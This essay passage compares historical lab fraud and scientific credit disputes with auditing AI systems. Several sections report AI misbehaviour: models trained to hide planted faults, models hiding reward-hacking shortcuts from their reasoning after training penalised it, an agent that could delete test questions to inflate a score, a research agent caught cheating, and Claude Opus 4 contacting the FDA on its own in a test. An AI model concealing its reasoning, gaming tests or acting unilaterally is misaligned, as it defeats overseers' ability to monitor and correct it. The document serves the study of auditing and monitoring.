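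Reading a sample of the answers can catch some of these problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen and colleagues checked that each benchmark drew out the fault itself and that the model had not misunderstood the test. When a benchmark's original AI judge was too slow, they could replace it with a stronger model after verifying that the new judge reproduced the original grading. That calibration has the same limit as the Cambridge radium measurement, because a new judge that matches the old one will reproduce its mistakes.

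Developers could also apply Regnault's test to an AI judge. They could swap the order of two answers, or reword them without changing their meaning. If the scores change, the judge is unreliable for that purpose. Having it score the same text twice is a much weaker test, because a judge that always favours long answers will favour them both times.

### Testing audits on planted faults

Researchers can create known cases by planting faults in models. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights anyone can download. Each had one of 14 hidden faults, such as flattering users or being loyal to a particular country. Half the models learned their fault from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained every model not to admit its fault, using a weaker method for some and a stronger one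 for others.

An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model and made ten guesses about the model's fault. The agent could always chat with the model it was investigating, and in most versions of the experiment it also had one extra tool. Another model judged whether any guess was right. This was easier than most AI judging because the judge could compare the guesses with the correct answer.

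| Tool | Audits that identified the fault |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Conversations from Petri | 30.9% |
| Changing internal activity to encourage honesty | 22.3% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |

The most successful tool had another AI model write the openings of many different texts, which the model under investigation then continued outside the usual chat format. Tools that used the investigated model's internal activity did less well, and two established methods of this kind, sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, gave the agent little help. On the models that were easiest to audit, the five internal tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average.

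Success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the fault. The best tool identified 86.6% of faults in models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession. In models that had learned from conversations, it did only modestly better than chat, and this advantage largely disappeared with the stronger training. A developer who had calibrated the tool only on the first group would have expected it to work as well on the others.

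Collins's objection to Weber's critics therefore applies here too. A planted fault stands in for one that arises during ordinary training, and nobody knows which method of planting gives the closest match. The success rates work well for comparing tools on a given kind of fault, but they are a poor estimate of how many natural faults an audit would miss.

Two tools could also find different things. With Petri's conversations, the agent identified a habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 when it could only chat. But it identified a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 audits, compared with 60 by chat. The study used an early version of Petri with its standard scenarios, many of which give a model a chance to commit serious sabotage. Someone could run those scenarios a thousand times, get very consistent results, and still overlook faults that the scenarios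 were unlikely to provoke, just as physicists who recorded only muons would have overlooked neutral currents.

Some tools produced useful clues when tested separately but did not work well with the agent, which used them too little, could not distinguish the clues from noise, or failed to work out what they meant. Developers therefore need to test an instrument together with whoever will use it. Wynn-Williams's amplifier likewise gave good results only after months of work by people who had learned how to run it.

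### When several instruments share an assumption

Hacking's argument about microscopes supports Lardner's advice to use different methods, but it is hard to know how different two methods are. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI agent that produces ten research papers, each with evidence that the next model has no hidden aims. If all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and the theory is wrong, they could all be misleading. Even if every paper is sound on its own terms, a person who treats them as independent will be far too confident.

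A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a model without hidden aims passes every test, while a model with hidden aims passes each test half the time. Let $f$ be the chance that the tests share a flaw that allows any model to pass. The chance that a model with hidden aims passes all $n$ tests is then

$$f + (1-f) \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n$$

Suppose the developer initially thinks the model is as likely as not to have hidden aims, and the model then passes ten tests. If the tests have no shared flaw, the probability of hidden aims falls to about 0.1%. If there is a 10% chance of a shared flaw, it falls only to about 9%, and a hundred more tests of the same kind would barely lower it further.

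The developer would do better to look for the flaw, because reducing $f$ to 1% would bring the probability of hidden aims down to about 1% with the original ten tests. One way to look for it is to run all ten tests on models in which researchers have planted hidden aims by several methods. If such a model passes every test, the tests probably share a weakness.

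## Notebooks, raw data and outside inspection

The paper strip from Wynn-Williams's counter let a second person recount the pulses. Most laboratory work leaves no such trace. A technician weighs a rat and puts it back in its cage, or a chemist uses up a sample in testing it, and whoever delegated the work then has little evidence of the result except what the technician or chemist wrote down.

A good record lets someone reconstruct the work long after it happened. Two centuries after Maskelyne dismissed David Kinnebrook, Mollon and Perkins could measure how erratic his timings had become because the Greenwich observing book still held his reading at each wire. They could not have done this if he had written down only the average for each star.

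Until 2013 the United States gave a patent to whoever invented something first, so companies had their researchers write in bound notebooks with numbered pages, which a colleague signed and dated. This made it hard to add a page a year later, though a researcher could still write something false on the day.

Records also let a principal check a small part of the work and draw conclusions about the rest. Suppose a share $f$ of a technician's entries is false, and the principal picks $n$ entries at random. The chance of picking at least one false entry is

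$$1 - (1-f)^n$$

If 5% of the entries are false, a random check of 20 will include at least one false entry 64% of the time, and a check of 60 will include one 95% of the time. The principal still has to recognise the false entry, which usually means comparing it with something else, such as the rat or the remains of the sample.

### Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories

Companies had to give the US government evidence that a new drug or pesticide was safe before selling it, and many paid outside laboratories to test it on animals. In the 1970s the largest of these laboratories was Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), near Chicago. The historians Rosner and Markowitz estimate in *"Ashamed" to Put His Name to It* that IBT conducted about 22,000 toxicology studies, 35% to 40% of all the tests that private laboratories did in the country.

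According to Monsanto's *Testing fraud* (2005), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found during a routine inspection in 1976 that IBT's raw data did not match its reports. Monsanto was an IBT customer and had reason to blame IBT alone, but nobody seriously disputes that the data were bad.

In IBT's raw records, investigators kept finding the letters "TBD", for "too badly decomposed", beside animals that had died. A pathologist cannot look for small tumours in a decomposed rat, so a report that gave full findings for such an animal had to be wrong. Staff had also replaced dead animals with live ones without recording the change, which could make a poisonous chemical look harmless.

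The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then ordered an audit of the IBT studies that manufacturers had used to get pesticides approved. An EPA official named Arnold told a meeting about the audit that IBT had done a large number of its studies satisfactorily. At the same meeting Arthur Pallotta, a consultant to the agency, said that few of them were free of "discrepancies, errors and omissions", and the EPA accepted that more than 80% of IBT's test results were invalid. These remarks come from a transcript quoted in Common Dreams' *"Poison Papers" Snapshot* (2017), an opinion article that accuses the agency of colluding with the industry. Arnold and Pallotta could both have been right, since a fifth of a very large number is still large, and a study with a few omissions may be sound.

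If four in five studies were invalid, anyone who checked two at random against the raw data would have had a 96% chance of finding at least one invalid study. So IBT lasted as long as it did because hardly anyone checked. Regulators normally read the finished reports. The manufacturers, as the principals, could have asked for the raw data, but a clean report helped them sell their product, so they had little reason to look for faults.

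In July 1980 the EPA decided to make manufacturers fill the gaps left by invalid studies, and to consider withdrawing a pesticide if all the evidence for it was invalid. Three years later EPA officials reported that many products had needed lengthy retesting, and that a court in Chicago had found three former IBT officials guilty of mail fraud.

### The Good Laboratory Practice rules

The FDA published its Good Laboratory Practice rules in December 1978, and the EPA adopted similar ones in 1983. They apply to the laboratory and animal studies that companies submit as evidence of safety.

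Under these rules, every study has one named study director, a scientist who is responsible for how the staff carry it out, how they interpret the results and what the report contains. The director must approve a written protocol before the work starts and record each later change with the reason for it. In a laboratory running hundreds of studies, this makes it harder for everyone to assume somebody else was in charge.

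The laboratory must keep its raw data, which the rules define as the original worksheets, notes and other records needed to reconstruct the study. Technicians write entries in ink as they work, then date and initial them. Anyone who corrects an entry must leave the original readable and explain the change. The laboratory also stores specimens, such as tissue slides, so that another pathologist can examine the tissue as well as the first pathologist's notes.

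A quality assurance unit checks that all this happens. Its members cannot take part in the study they monitor. They inspect the work in progress, report problems to management and compare the final report with the raw data, as the FDA's inspectors did at IBT. They are independent of the study but not of the company, which pays them. If the managers want a false result, they can ignore the unit or fill it with people who will not object.

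Government inspectors can examine a laboratory's records and specimens without depending on the company in that way, and the FDA can refuse to consider a study if the laboratory keeps them out. According to EPA's *Good Laboratory Practices Standards Compliance Monitoring Program*, the agency's inspectors collect physical samples as well as documents, and gather the evidence needed for a prosecution.

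The rules make fraud laborious. To hide the death of one rat, staff would have to invent months of body weights, keep them consistent with the feeding records, and find tissue from another animal to put in the archive. Someone would have to initial every false entry, and a quality inspector might inspect the work while this was going on.

Some people will still go to the trouble of faking data. Around 1990 the EPA discovered that Craven Laboratories, a Texas company that measured pesticide residues, had been falsifying its results. Monsanto describes that fraud alongside the one at Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT).

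The rules also do little about honest work that is badly designed. If a chemical causes tumours in one rat in 20 and a laboratory gives it to ten rats, there is a 60% chance that none of them will develop a tumour. With 50 rats, that chance falls to about 8%. The ten-rat study would probably miss the danger even if the director followed the protocol exactly and the raw data were perfect. An inspector who compares the report with the records will approve both studies.

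Delay can also make an inspection less useful. GAO's *Good Laboratory Practices*, a 2014 review by the audit office of the US Congress, measured how long the EPA's pesticide office took, on average, to review the results of laboratory inspections. Until that review, the office may keep relying on studies that the EPA has reason to doubt.

### Annie Dookhan's drug tests

Annie Dookhan was a chemist at the Hinton state laboratory in Boston, where her job was to test suspected drugs that police had seized. She often identified a sample by looking at it and then filled in the forms as if she had tested it, a practice chemists call "dry labbing".

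The laboratory had a second chemist check the first chemist's preliminary tests by running part of the sample through an instrument that identifies a substance from its molecular fragments. When the instrument's result did not match Dookhan's, the sample came back to her, and she sometimes added a known drug to it so that the next run would match. The instrument then correctly identified what was in the altered sample, but the result was false for the original one. The second chemist's result was not independent of Dookhan's, because she controlled the sample they both tested.

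Routine paperwork did not expose her because hers was complete, and the form for a skipped test looked the same as the form for a completed one. Her output was more suspicious, since she reported far more results than her colleagues. Glenn Cunha, the state's Inspector General, said that other chemists "repeatedly complained to superiors" about her, and that supervisors told them her actions were not their concern (GBH, 2014).

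Dookhan was finally caught through the log that tracked where samples were. In June 2011 she took 90 samples from the evidence store without signing them out, then tried to hide this by filling in the log afterwards with someone else's initials. She alone wrote her test notes, so she could put anything in them, but other people used the evidence log, and its entries had to match where the samples actually were.

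The state health department (MDPH), which ran the laboratory, treated the matter as a paperwork fault in 90 cases and did not ask its reviewer to check whether the test results were accurate. Dookhan resigned in March 2012. Much more emerged after July, when the state moved the laboratory to its public safety department and investigators examined her work thoroughly. The state's highest court eventually dismissed more than 21,000 drug cases.

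Massachusetts Office of the Inspector General's *Inspector General Cunha Releases Hinton Drug Lab Report Finding Dookhan Acted Alone* (2014) reports that a 15-month investigation found that no other chemist had deliberately falsified results, but that negligent managers, poor training and a lack of professional standards had made Dookhan's conduct possible. The full report, quoted by the Associated Press (2014), said the directors "provided almost no supervision". New England Innocence Project's *Annie Dookhan is Not the Point* (2014) puts more weight on the lack of any feedback independent of management, which kept outsiders from seeing the problems. That emphasis seems right, because the colleagues who suspected Dookhan could complain only to the people who were failing to supervise her.

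The finding that Dookhan acted alone is less certain than it sounds. Segal (2016), in an affidavit for the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts, points out that the Inspector General concentrated on whether chemists had added drugs to samples. The term "dry labbing" appears only once in the 2014 report. The Union was not neutral, since it was seeking relief for people whose convictions rested on Dookhan's work, and its objection does not show that anyone else skipped tests. But the Inspector General was less likely to find skipped tests while focusing on added drugs.

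In a follow-up, the Massachusetts Office of the Inspector General also found that the laboratory had classified two substances as illegal when neither was illegal under state law. An honest chemist could have tested such a sample carefully, recorded everything and still sent a misleading result to court. Checking worksheets against samples would not have revealed the mistake, because it was in the list everyone used.

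### What an AI agent's log contains

An AI agent leaves a much fuller record than Dookhan or the staff of IBT. The software that runs it can log every command, file change and result with a timestamp. If the agent cannot edit that log, it is more like the evidence log in Boston than a chemist's own notes. A developer can also repeat much of the work by running the saved program on the same data, whereas nobody could repeat a test on a rat that had died two years earlier.

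Agents' records are too long for people to read in full, so Chen and colleagues used AI monitors to go through them. People can read a random sample, but if an agent misbehaves in one action in a thousand, they would need to read about 3,000 actions to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

A log of actions also may not show why the agent took them. Suppose an agent deletes 12 of the 300 questions in a safety test, and the model's score goes up. The agent may have deleted them because they were duplicates or because the model got them wrong. The logged command is the same in both cases. A person who examines the deleted questions can probably tell which reason it was, but first has to find that command among thousands.

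The chain of thought can make this much easier, since an agent may write that it is deleting the questions to raise the score. But the agent produces that text itself, so it has some of the weaknesses of Dookhan's forms. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) gave models test questions with hints about the right answer. When the models used the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. Both models are now old, but the result shows that a model can write pages of plausible reasoning and leave out what decided its answer.

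### How training can spoil the record

Training can make this worse, as Google found by accident. Google meant to penalise a model for reward hacking, but in one training run the penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning. The model could then avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less. Dragan and Popa (2026) give this in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

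Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a run in which terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, which is only roughly true, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start the numbers changed like this:

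| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

The number of hidden shortcuts roughly quadrupled while the model wrote about hacking less often, so anyone who judged progress by what it wrote would have thought the training was going well. Similarly, if a laboratory punished chemists for writing down their mistakes, they would record fewer of them without necessarily making fewer.

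The passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) also mentions a comparable run in which the process that gave out penalties no longer had access to the reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change. However, this was a small run that did not contribute to any released model, and a different model might respond more or less strongly.

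Developers can avoid that mistake, but written reasoning may still become less informative. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang and colleagues studied two abilities that could contribute to this. One is how well a model can solve problems without writing out its reasoning, because a model that can do so relies less on writing it down. The other is how well a model can control what its written reasoning contains, because a model with good control could leave something out.

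Wang and colleagues found that models reason better silently as they get better at predicting text in their initial training, and that some changes to a model's design also improve silent reasoning. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model with rewards, can increase its control over its reasoning, as can training on text written by other models. Developers do most of these things to make models more capable. Although the two abilities are imperfect proxies, since a model that could hide its reasoning might never do so, the researchers expect models to become harder to monitor as they improve.

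This may happen without anyone noticing. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control over its reasoning than any model available in October 2026, and that people did not know this when Google released it because the test did not yet exist. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported from AISI's own testing that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems, including visible reasoning, are weakening.

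An admission of cheating in a model's reasoning is still good evidence that it cheated, because there is little reason for a model to produce a false one. A lack of admissions is much weaker evidence that it didn't cheat, and will probably get weaker, as Anthropic warned about the monitor in its August study. Developers can partly protect themselves by also checking the model's actions and results for cheating, as Google did when it examined the solutions.

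### Letting an outsider see the records

A developer that keeps good logs can still report them selectively, as IBT did with its raw data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has carried out the most thorough outside inspection of an AI developer so far, a study of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. They held about 15 interviews and accepted no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models.

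*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR calling its access to Anthropic unprecedented. The access included unpublished data about training, such as how much computing power went into each kind of training, and benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

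Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) before publication. METR states in the report that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR had kept the right to tell readers about important redactions, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

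The published evidence supports a much less definite conclusion. METR's main public measure is a combined benchmark score, which it estimates was rising 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable choices in the analysis give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and a comparison that includes models from all developers gives 1.4. To understand why METR settled on two, readers have to trust its account of the unpublished evidence. METR adds that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another inspector with the same access might have reached a different figure.

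The visit did expose a difference between what Anthropic knew and what it had published. In its public risk report in August, the company said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. METR also saw the private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the central estimate of the speedup in that version was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

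The public wording was accurate, so this case is very different from IBT's. But METR found the problem the same way the FDA did, by comparing the report with the records behind it. Anthropic deserves credit for letting an outsider do this and publish the criticism.

METR, however, could see and publish only what Anthropic allowed, whereas an EPA inspector can take samples away and use them in a prosecution. An organisation that needs a developer's permission for its next visit may also be reluctant to offend the developer, though METR's reviews show little sign of this.

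When a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, Anthropic declined to give it the unredacted report. In the company's reply of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) accepts that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and calls it a trade-off that the company is still assessing. Mowshowitz thinks the US Congress should use its legal powers to get the full version. If a few legislators or a second evaluator read it confidentially, the public still could not check the figures, but they would not have to rely on METR's word alone, and the information would not go to Anthropic's competitors.

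Illinois is the first state to require large developers of the most advanced AI models to have independent audits every year, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Outside inspection of these developers will then no longer depend on their invitation.

Annual visits may be too infrequent for a company that replaces its models every few months, because the auditor would mostly see records of models no longer in use. The pesticide rules deal with a similar problem by having a quality unit inside the laboratory watch each study as it happens, with government inspectors checking the unit's work later. AI developers could do the same if they kept complete logs of their agents' work and let auditors choose which logs to open.

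## Who gets the credit and who answers for mistakes

An auditor who finds a serious error in a study also has to find out who is responsible. In science, the first people to ask are the authors. The paper builds their reputation, which can bring them jobs, grants and prizes. In return, they have to answer questions about the work and correct it if it is wrong.

Most papers once had only one author. According to a 2008 post on The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, this unwritten rule lasted from the late 1600s to the 1920s and worked well for assigning both credit and responsibility. It worked less well when other people had done much of the work, because readers might not know whom to ask about it.

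### Papin's text and Boyle's name

Denis Papin carried out and wrote up the experiments for Boyle's 1680 book, and Boyle named him in the preface as the inventor of the new two-cylinder pump. Boyle may have given him too much credit. *La machine pneumatique à deux cylindres*, an editorial note in the collected works of the Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens, reports that Papin built the pump from an idea Huygens had. Neither Boyle nor Papin mentioned Huygens in connection with the pump.

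Papin seems to have accepted the arrangement. In the preface to his own treatise on a pressure cooker, he called the 1680 volume Boyle's. Boyle was more careful about his own credit. According to The Scholarly Kitchen, he had the editor of the Royal Society's journal record when his letters arrived, because he feared others would steal his ideas.

Boyle said only in general terms that he had seen some of the lesser experiments, so a reader could not tell which ones. He was responsible for the whole book, but only Papin could have answered some questions about it.

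### Fleming and Leavitt at Harvard

Edward Pickering, who directed the Harvard College Observatory from the 1870s, employed women as human computers to study photographs of the sky on glass plates. Williamina Fleming was his housekeeper before she joined them in 1881. In 1890 the observatory published a catalogue of more than 10,000 stars, classified by their spectra. Harvard Plate Stacks' *Williamina Fleming* lists Pickering as the catalogue's author, but notes that he credited Fleming with the "greater portion of the work" of measuring and classifying the spectra and preparing the catalogue.

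An acknowledgement inside a publication is easily lost when other people cite the work. Fleming noticed a bright cloud with a semicircular notch, now called the Horsehead Nebula, on a plate from 1888. Pickering published the find in 1890 and gave her credit. *The First Computer*, by McGrath, reports that the astronomer John Dreyer credited it to "Pickering" in his 1895 index of nebulae, and that Harvard's own publications named Fleming as the discoverer in 1908. McGrath blames Dreyer's reluctance to credit women. That is possible, but an index with room for one name will often list the head of the laboratory.

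Pickering did more to earn his place on the title page than many principals. In an 1893 paper reproduced in MacTutor's *Some papers by Mina Fleming*, Fleming wrote that he had personally confirmed each of the 23 variable stars (stars whose brightness changes) found from photographs of spectra before publishing them. She pointed out that anyone could re-examine a photographic plate years later, whereas an observer at a telescope leaves only a statement of what they saw. Two skilled observers had tried to confirm one of Harvard's variable stars by eye, and both decided that it did not vary. When they compared notes, they found that they had been watching different stars, and neither was the right one.

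Henrietta Leavitt, who earned 30 cents an hour from 1903, made the group's most important discovery using the plates. She studied variable stars in the Small Magellanic Cloud, which are all at roughly the same distance from Earth, so the ones that look brighter really are brighter. She found that the brighter stars had longer cycles. Astronomers could then time a distant star of this type, infer its true brightness, and calculate its distance from how faint it looked. Edwin Hubble later used the method to show that there are other galaxies.

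*Periods of 25 Variable Stars in the Small Magellanic Cloud* (1912) came out under Pickering's name, with full credit to Leavitt in the first paragraph, according to Linda Hall Library's *Henrietta Swan Leavitt* (2024). The main index of astronomical papers now lists it as Leavitt and Pickering (1912).

Readers in 1912 could see the period Leavitt gave each star and its greatest and least brightness, but her papers did not explain how she had constructed the light curves, the graphs of brightness over time. Breuval, Huang and Riess had to consult her notebook to find out for *The Legacy of Henrietta Leavitt* (2025). They recovered measurements for all 25 stars, and 17 produced a clear curve that resembled the modern one. For 19 stars, her periods agreed with modern values to about a hundredth of a day on average. Her largest proportional error was a period of 1.76 days instead of 1.87, for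 a star with only 21 observations spread over more than 2,000 cycles.

Breuval and colleagues also found that the measurements overstated the brightness of the faintest stars, partly because of how photographic plates respond to light. A second person measuring the same plates would probably have made the same error, no matter how the two shared the credit.

Checking other people's work brought less recognition than making discoveries. Fleming spent much of her time correcting her colleagues' results for publication. Her journal for March 1900, also in MacTutor, shows her questioning or changing the remarks in Annie Cannon's classification of the southern stars. She wrote that life would be "a most beautiful dream" if she could do only original work. Pickering told her that the editing was more valuable to the observatory. He paid her $1,500 a year, while some of the male assistants received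 $2,500.

### The agreement over the oil-drop papers

In December 1909, a doctoral student named Harvey Fletcher asked Robert Millikan, a physicist at the University of Chicago, for a thesis topic. Millikan and another student, Louis Begeman, had been trying to measure the charge of the electron by holding a charged water droplet still between two metal plates, but each droplet evaporated in about two seconds, so they needed a liquid that would last longer.

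Fletcher, in *My work with Millikan on the oil-drop experiment*, recalls buying an atomiser and some watch oil at a drugstore one afternoon. He cut two plates from sheet brass and connected them to a 1,000-volt battery, and by the next day he could make individual drops rise and fall by switching the electric field on and off. He had a reasonable value for the electron's charge before Millikan had seen the apparatus. Millikan then stopped working with Begeman and worked with Fletcher on most afternoons for the next two years.

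Fletcher wrote more of the first paper than Millikan did, by his own account, including much of the part on Stokes's law, which relates a drop's size to the speed at which it falls. He expected them to be joint authors. In about June 1910, Millikan came to his apartment while he was looking after his month-old daughter. Millikan told him that a student who used a published paper as a thesis had to be its only author. It was obvious to Fletcher that Millikan wanted the first paper for himself, and he agreed to take a later one. They divided the five papers like this, although they had done the experiments for all of them together:

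| Subject | Published | Named author |
|---|---|---|
| Charge of the electron and correction of Stokes's law | September 1910 | Millikan |
| Disagreements between measurements of the charge | January 1911 | Millikan and Fletcher |
| Theory of Brownian motion, the jiggling of small particles | January 1911 | Fletcher |
| Charges on ions in gases | June 1911 | Millikan and Fletcher |
| Test of the theory of Brownian motion (Fletcher's thesis) | July and August 1911 | Fletcher |

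The first paper contributed greatly to Millikan's Nobel Prize in 1923. Fletcher let a friend publish his account only after his own death, so that nobody could think he stood to gain from it.

The only evidence for the conversation in the apartment is a memoir Fletcher wrote in 1967, more than fifty years later. Perry (2007), in *Remembering the oil-drop experiment*, compares it with Millikan's 1950 autobiography, in which Millikan says he was on a train in September 1909 when he thought of using oil, three months before Fletcher asked for a topic. Perry thinks either man could have misremembered, and points out that Millikan had worked on the problem for more than a year before Fletcher arrived and continued for years after Fletcher left. That work justifies giving Millikan a large share of the credit, but it does not explain why Fletcher's name is missing from a paper about experiments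 they did together.

The text of that paper was more informative than the author line. Millikan named Fletcher five times and reported that the two men's average timings of a drop generally differed by less than a hundredth of a second. Readers could see that two observers had checked each other, but they could not tell that Fletcher had written much of the correction to Stokes's law, so they would not have known to ask him about it. Millikan knew, and he wrote to Fletcher when a 1912 article questioned some of the equations the two men had used.

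Fletcher was also in a weak position to object. Millikan had helped him get into graduate school and find paid work, and was supervising his degree. Millikan later recommended him to Western Electric, which led to a distinguished career in acoustics. A student with that much to lose is unlikely to contradict his supervisor in public about either credit or data.

### The modern rules

Many journals now follow the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which sets four conditions for authorship. Authors must have contributed substantially to the study's design or data, helped to write or revise the paper, and approved the final version. Since 2013 they have also had to agree to be accountable for the whole paper, which includes making sure somebody investigates any doubts about its accuracy. Authors need not be able to do every part themselves, but they should know which colleague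 is responsible for which part.

Under these rules, Papin and Fletcher would have been authors, but a technician who collects all the data and never comments on a draft would get a line of thanks at most. The committee tells principals not to exclude people by denying them the chance to comment, but journal editors can seldom tell whether that has happened.

*When Authorship Fails*, a 1997 paper by Drummond Rennie, Veronica Yank and Ezekiel Emanuel, proposed a more direct solution, in which papers would list what each contributor had done and name guarantors who would answer for the whole. Many journals now ask for a contribution statement, often using a standard list of 14 roles called CRediT. The "validation" role covers checking that results can be reproduced, so someone doing Fleming's checking today could at least get public credit for it. But the authors usually write these statements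 themselves, and a label such as "investigation" does not identify who made a particular measurement.

Since 2017, many British universities and research institutes have signed the Technician Commitment, a promise to improve technicians' visibility, recognition and careers.

Uncredited technicians are hard to count because papers don't list the people they leave out. Ross, Glennon and colleagues (2022) addressed this in *Women are credited less in science than men* by comparing publications with the payrolls of nearly 10,000 American research teams. About 21% of the men and 12% of the women ever appeared as an author. These figures include everyone from undergraduates to professors, so the share for technicians alone was probably lower. Many of the others may have done too little to qualify as authors, and payroll records don't show how much each person contributed.

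In *Illuminating Women's Hidden Contribution to Historical Theoretical Population Genetics*, Dung, López and colleagues (2019) looked for programmers thanked in the acknowledgements of papers in one journal. In the 1970s, women were 59% of these programmers but only 7% of the authors. One of the programmers, Margaret Wu, did the numerical work for a 1975 paper whose method geneticists still use.

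### A technician who exposed his principal

Credit gives principals a reason to be careful, since they lose their reputation if the work turns out to be wrong. It also gives them a reason to hide mistakes, and a technician may be the only other person who has seen the original data.

In 2000 Walter DeNino was a technician in the laboratory of Eric Poehlman, a well-known researcher on ageing at the University of Vermont. Poehlman expected cholesterol levels to get worse with age, but the data did not show this. He took the file home, and when he returned it the trend had reversed. DeNino compared the new file with the patients' original records, found that the numbers had changed, and reported Poehlman to the university. Poehlman eventually admitted to using false data in grant applications over many years, and in 2006 a judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison (Jeneen Interlandi,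 *An Unwelcome Discovery*, 2006).

DeNino could report Poehlman's fraud because he had access to the records and could complain to someone outside the laboratory. He had once been Poehlman's student and admired him, so he took a considerable risk with his career. Annie Dookhan's colleagues were just as suspicious of her, but they complained to supervisors who ignored them. Neither case suggests that authorship matters much to whether a technician reports fraud.

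### Why journals do not accept AI authors

After several papers listed ChatGPT as an author, *Nature* announced in January 2023 that it would not accept a language model as one, because an author has to be accountable for the work. The medical editors' committee adopted the same rule that year, as did arXiv, the server where many scientists post papers before publication. People who sign a paper on arXiv take full responsibility for its contents, however they produced them. One exception was Agents4Science, a 2025 conference that required an AI system to be the main author of each paper.

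The usual rule is sensible, because an AI agent does not build a career on good work or lose a job over bad work. When Chen and colleagues caught one of their agents cheating, they disqualified its method. Developers can train a model to behave differently, but that is more like altering a worker than holding one responsible. Nobody can later question the copy of the model that did the work, either. A new copy does not remember the work, so it can only read the logs and suggest why the earlier copy acted as it did, and the developer may have withdrawn the model by then.

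A model can sometimes report suspected misconduct, as DeNino did. In its system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025), Anthropic described a test in which the model had access to email and instructions to act boldly. When the model found evidence that a drug company planned to falsify safety data, it wrote to the FDA. Anthropic warned that a model might do this based on incomplete or misleading information. DeNino had checked the patients' records before he accused anyone, but a model that sees only the files somebody gives it may be unable to do a similar check.

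### Two ways of crediting AI in 2026

Credit for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is still unsettled. Understanding AI credited "an Anthropic mathematician" in its headline, while Mowshowitz (November 2026) named the model first in the title *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge, who described guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Who gets the credit matters for mathematicians' careers, but it hardly affects whether anyone should believe the proof, because a computer has checked every step.

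Three days after that proof appeared, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a fast method for finding minimum spanning trees, the sets of links that connect all the points in a network with the least total weight. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", as Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). Their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify the work. This contribution statement is better than most because it separates finding the result from checking it, so readers can see what the three researchers are vouching for. Someone who has simplified an argument has usually understood it, so their names on the paper are some evidence that the result is correct.

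Many papers get much less attention from the people who sign them. On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month and called the limit a stopgap in response to AI. It reported in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and that moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Monthly submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (November 2026). The limit may still make some people choose which papers deserve their name, but it cannot ensure that they check those papers.

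### What a human signature is worth

Suppose a share $e$ of AI-produced papers contains a serious error, and the person asked to sign has a chance $d$ of noticing it and refusing. Among the papers that person does sign, the share with an error is

$$\frac{e(1-d)}{1-ed}$$

If one paper in ten has an error and the signer notices half of these errors, about 5% of the signed papers will be wrong. If the signer notices one error in twenty, 9.5% will be wrong, and if the signer notices none, 10% will be. So a signature from someone who could not have found an error is no evidence that the paper is free of it.

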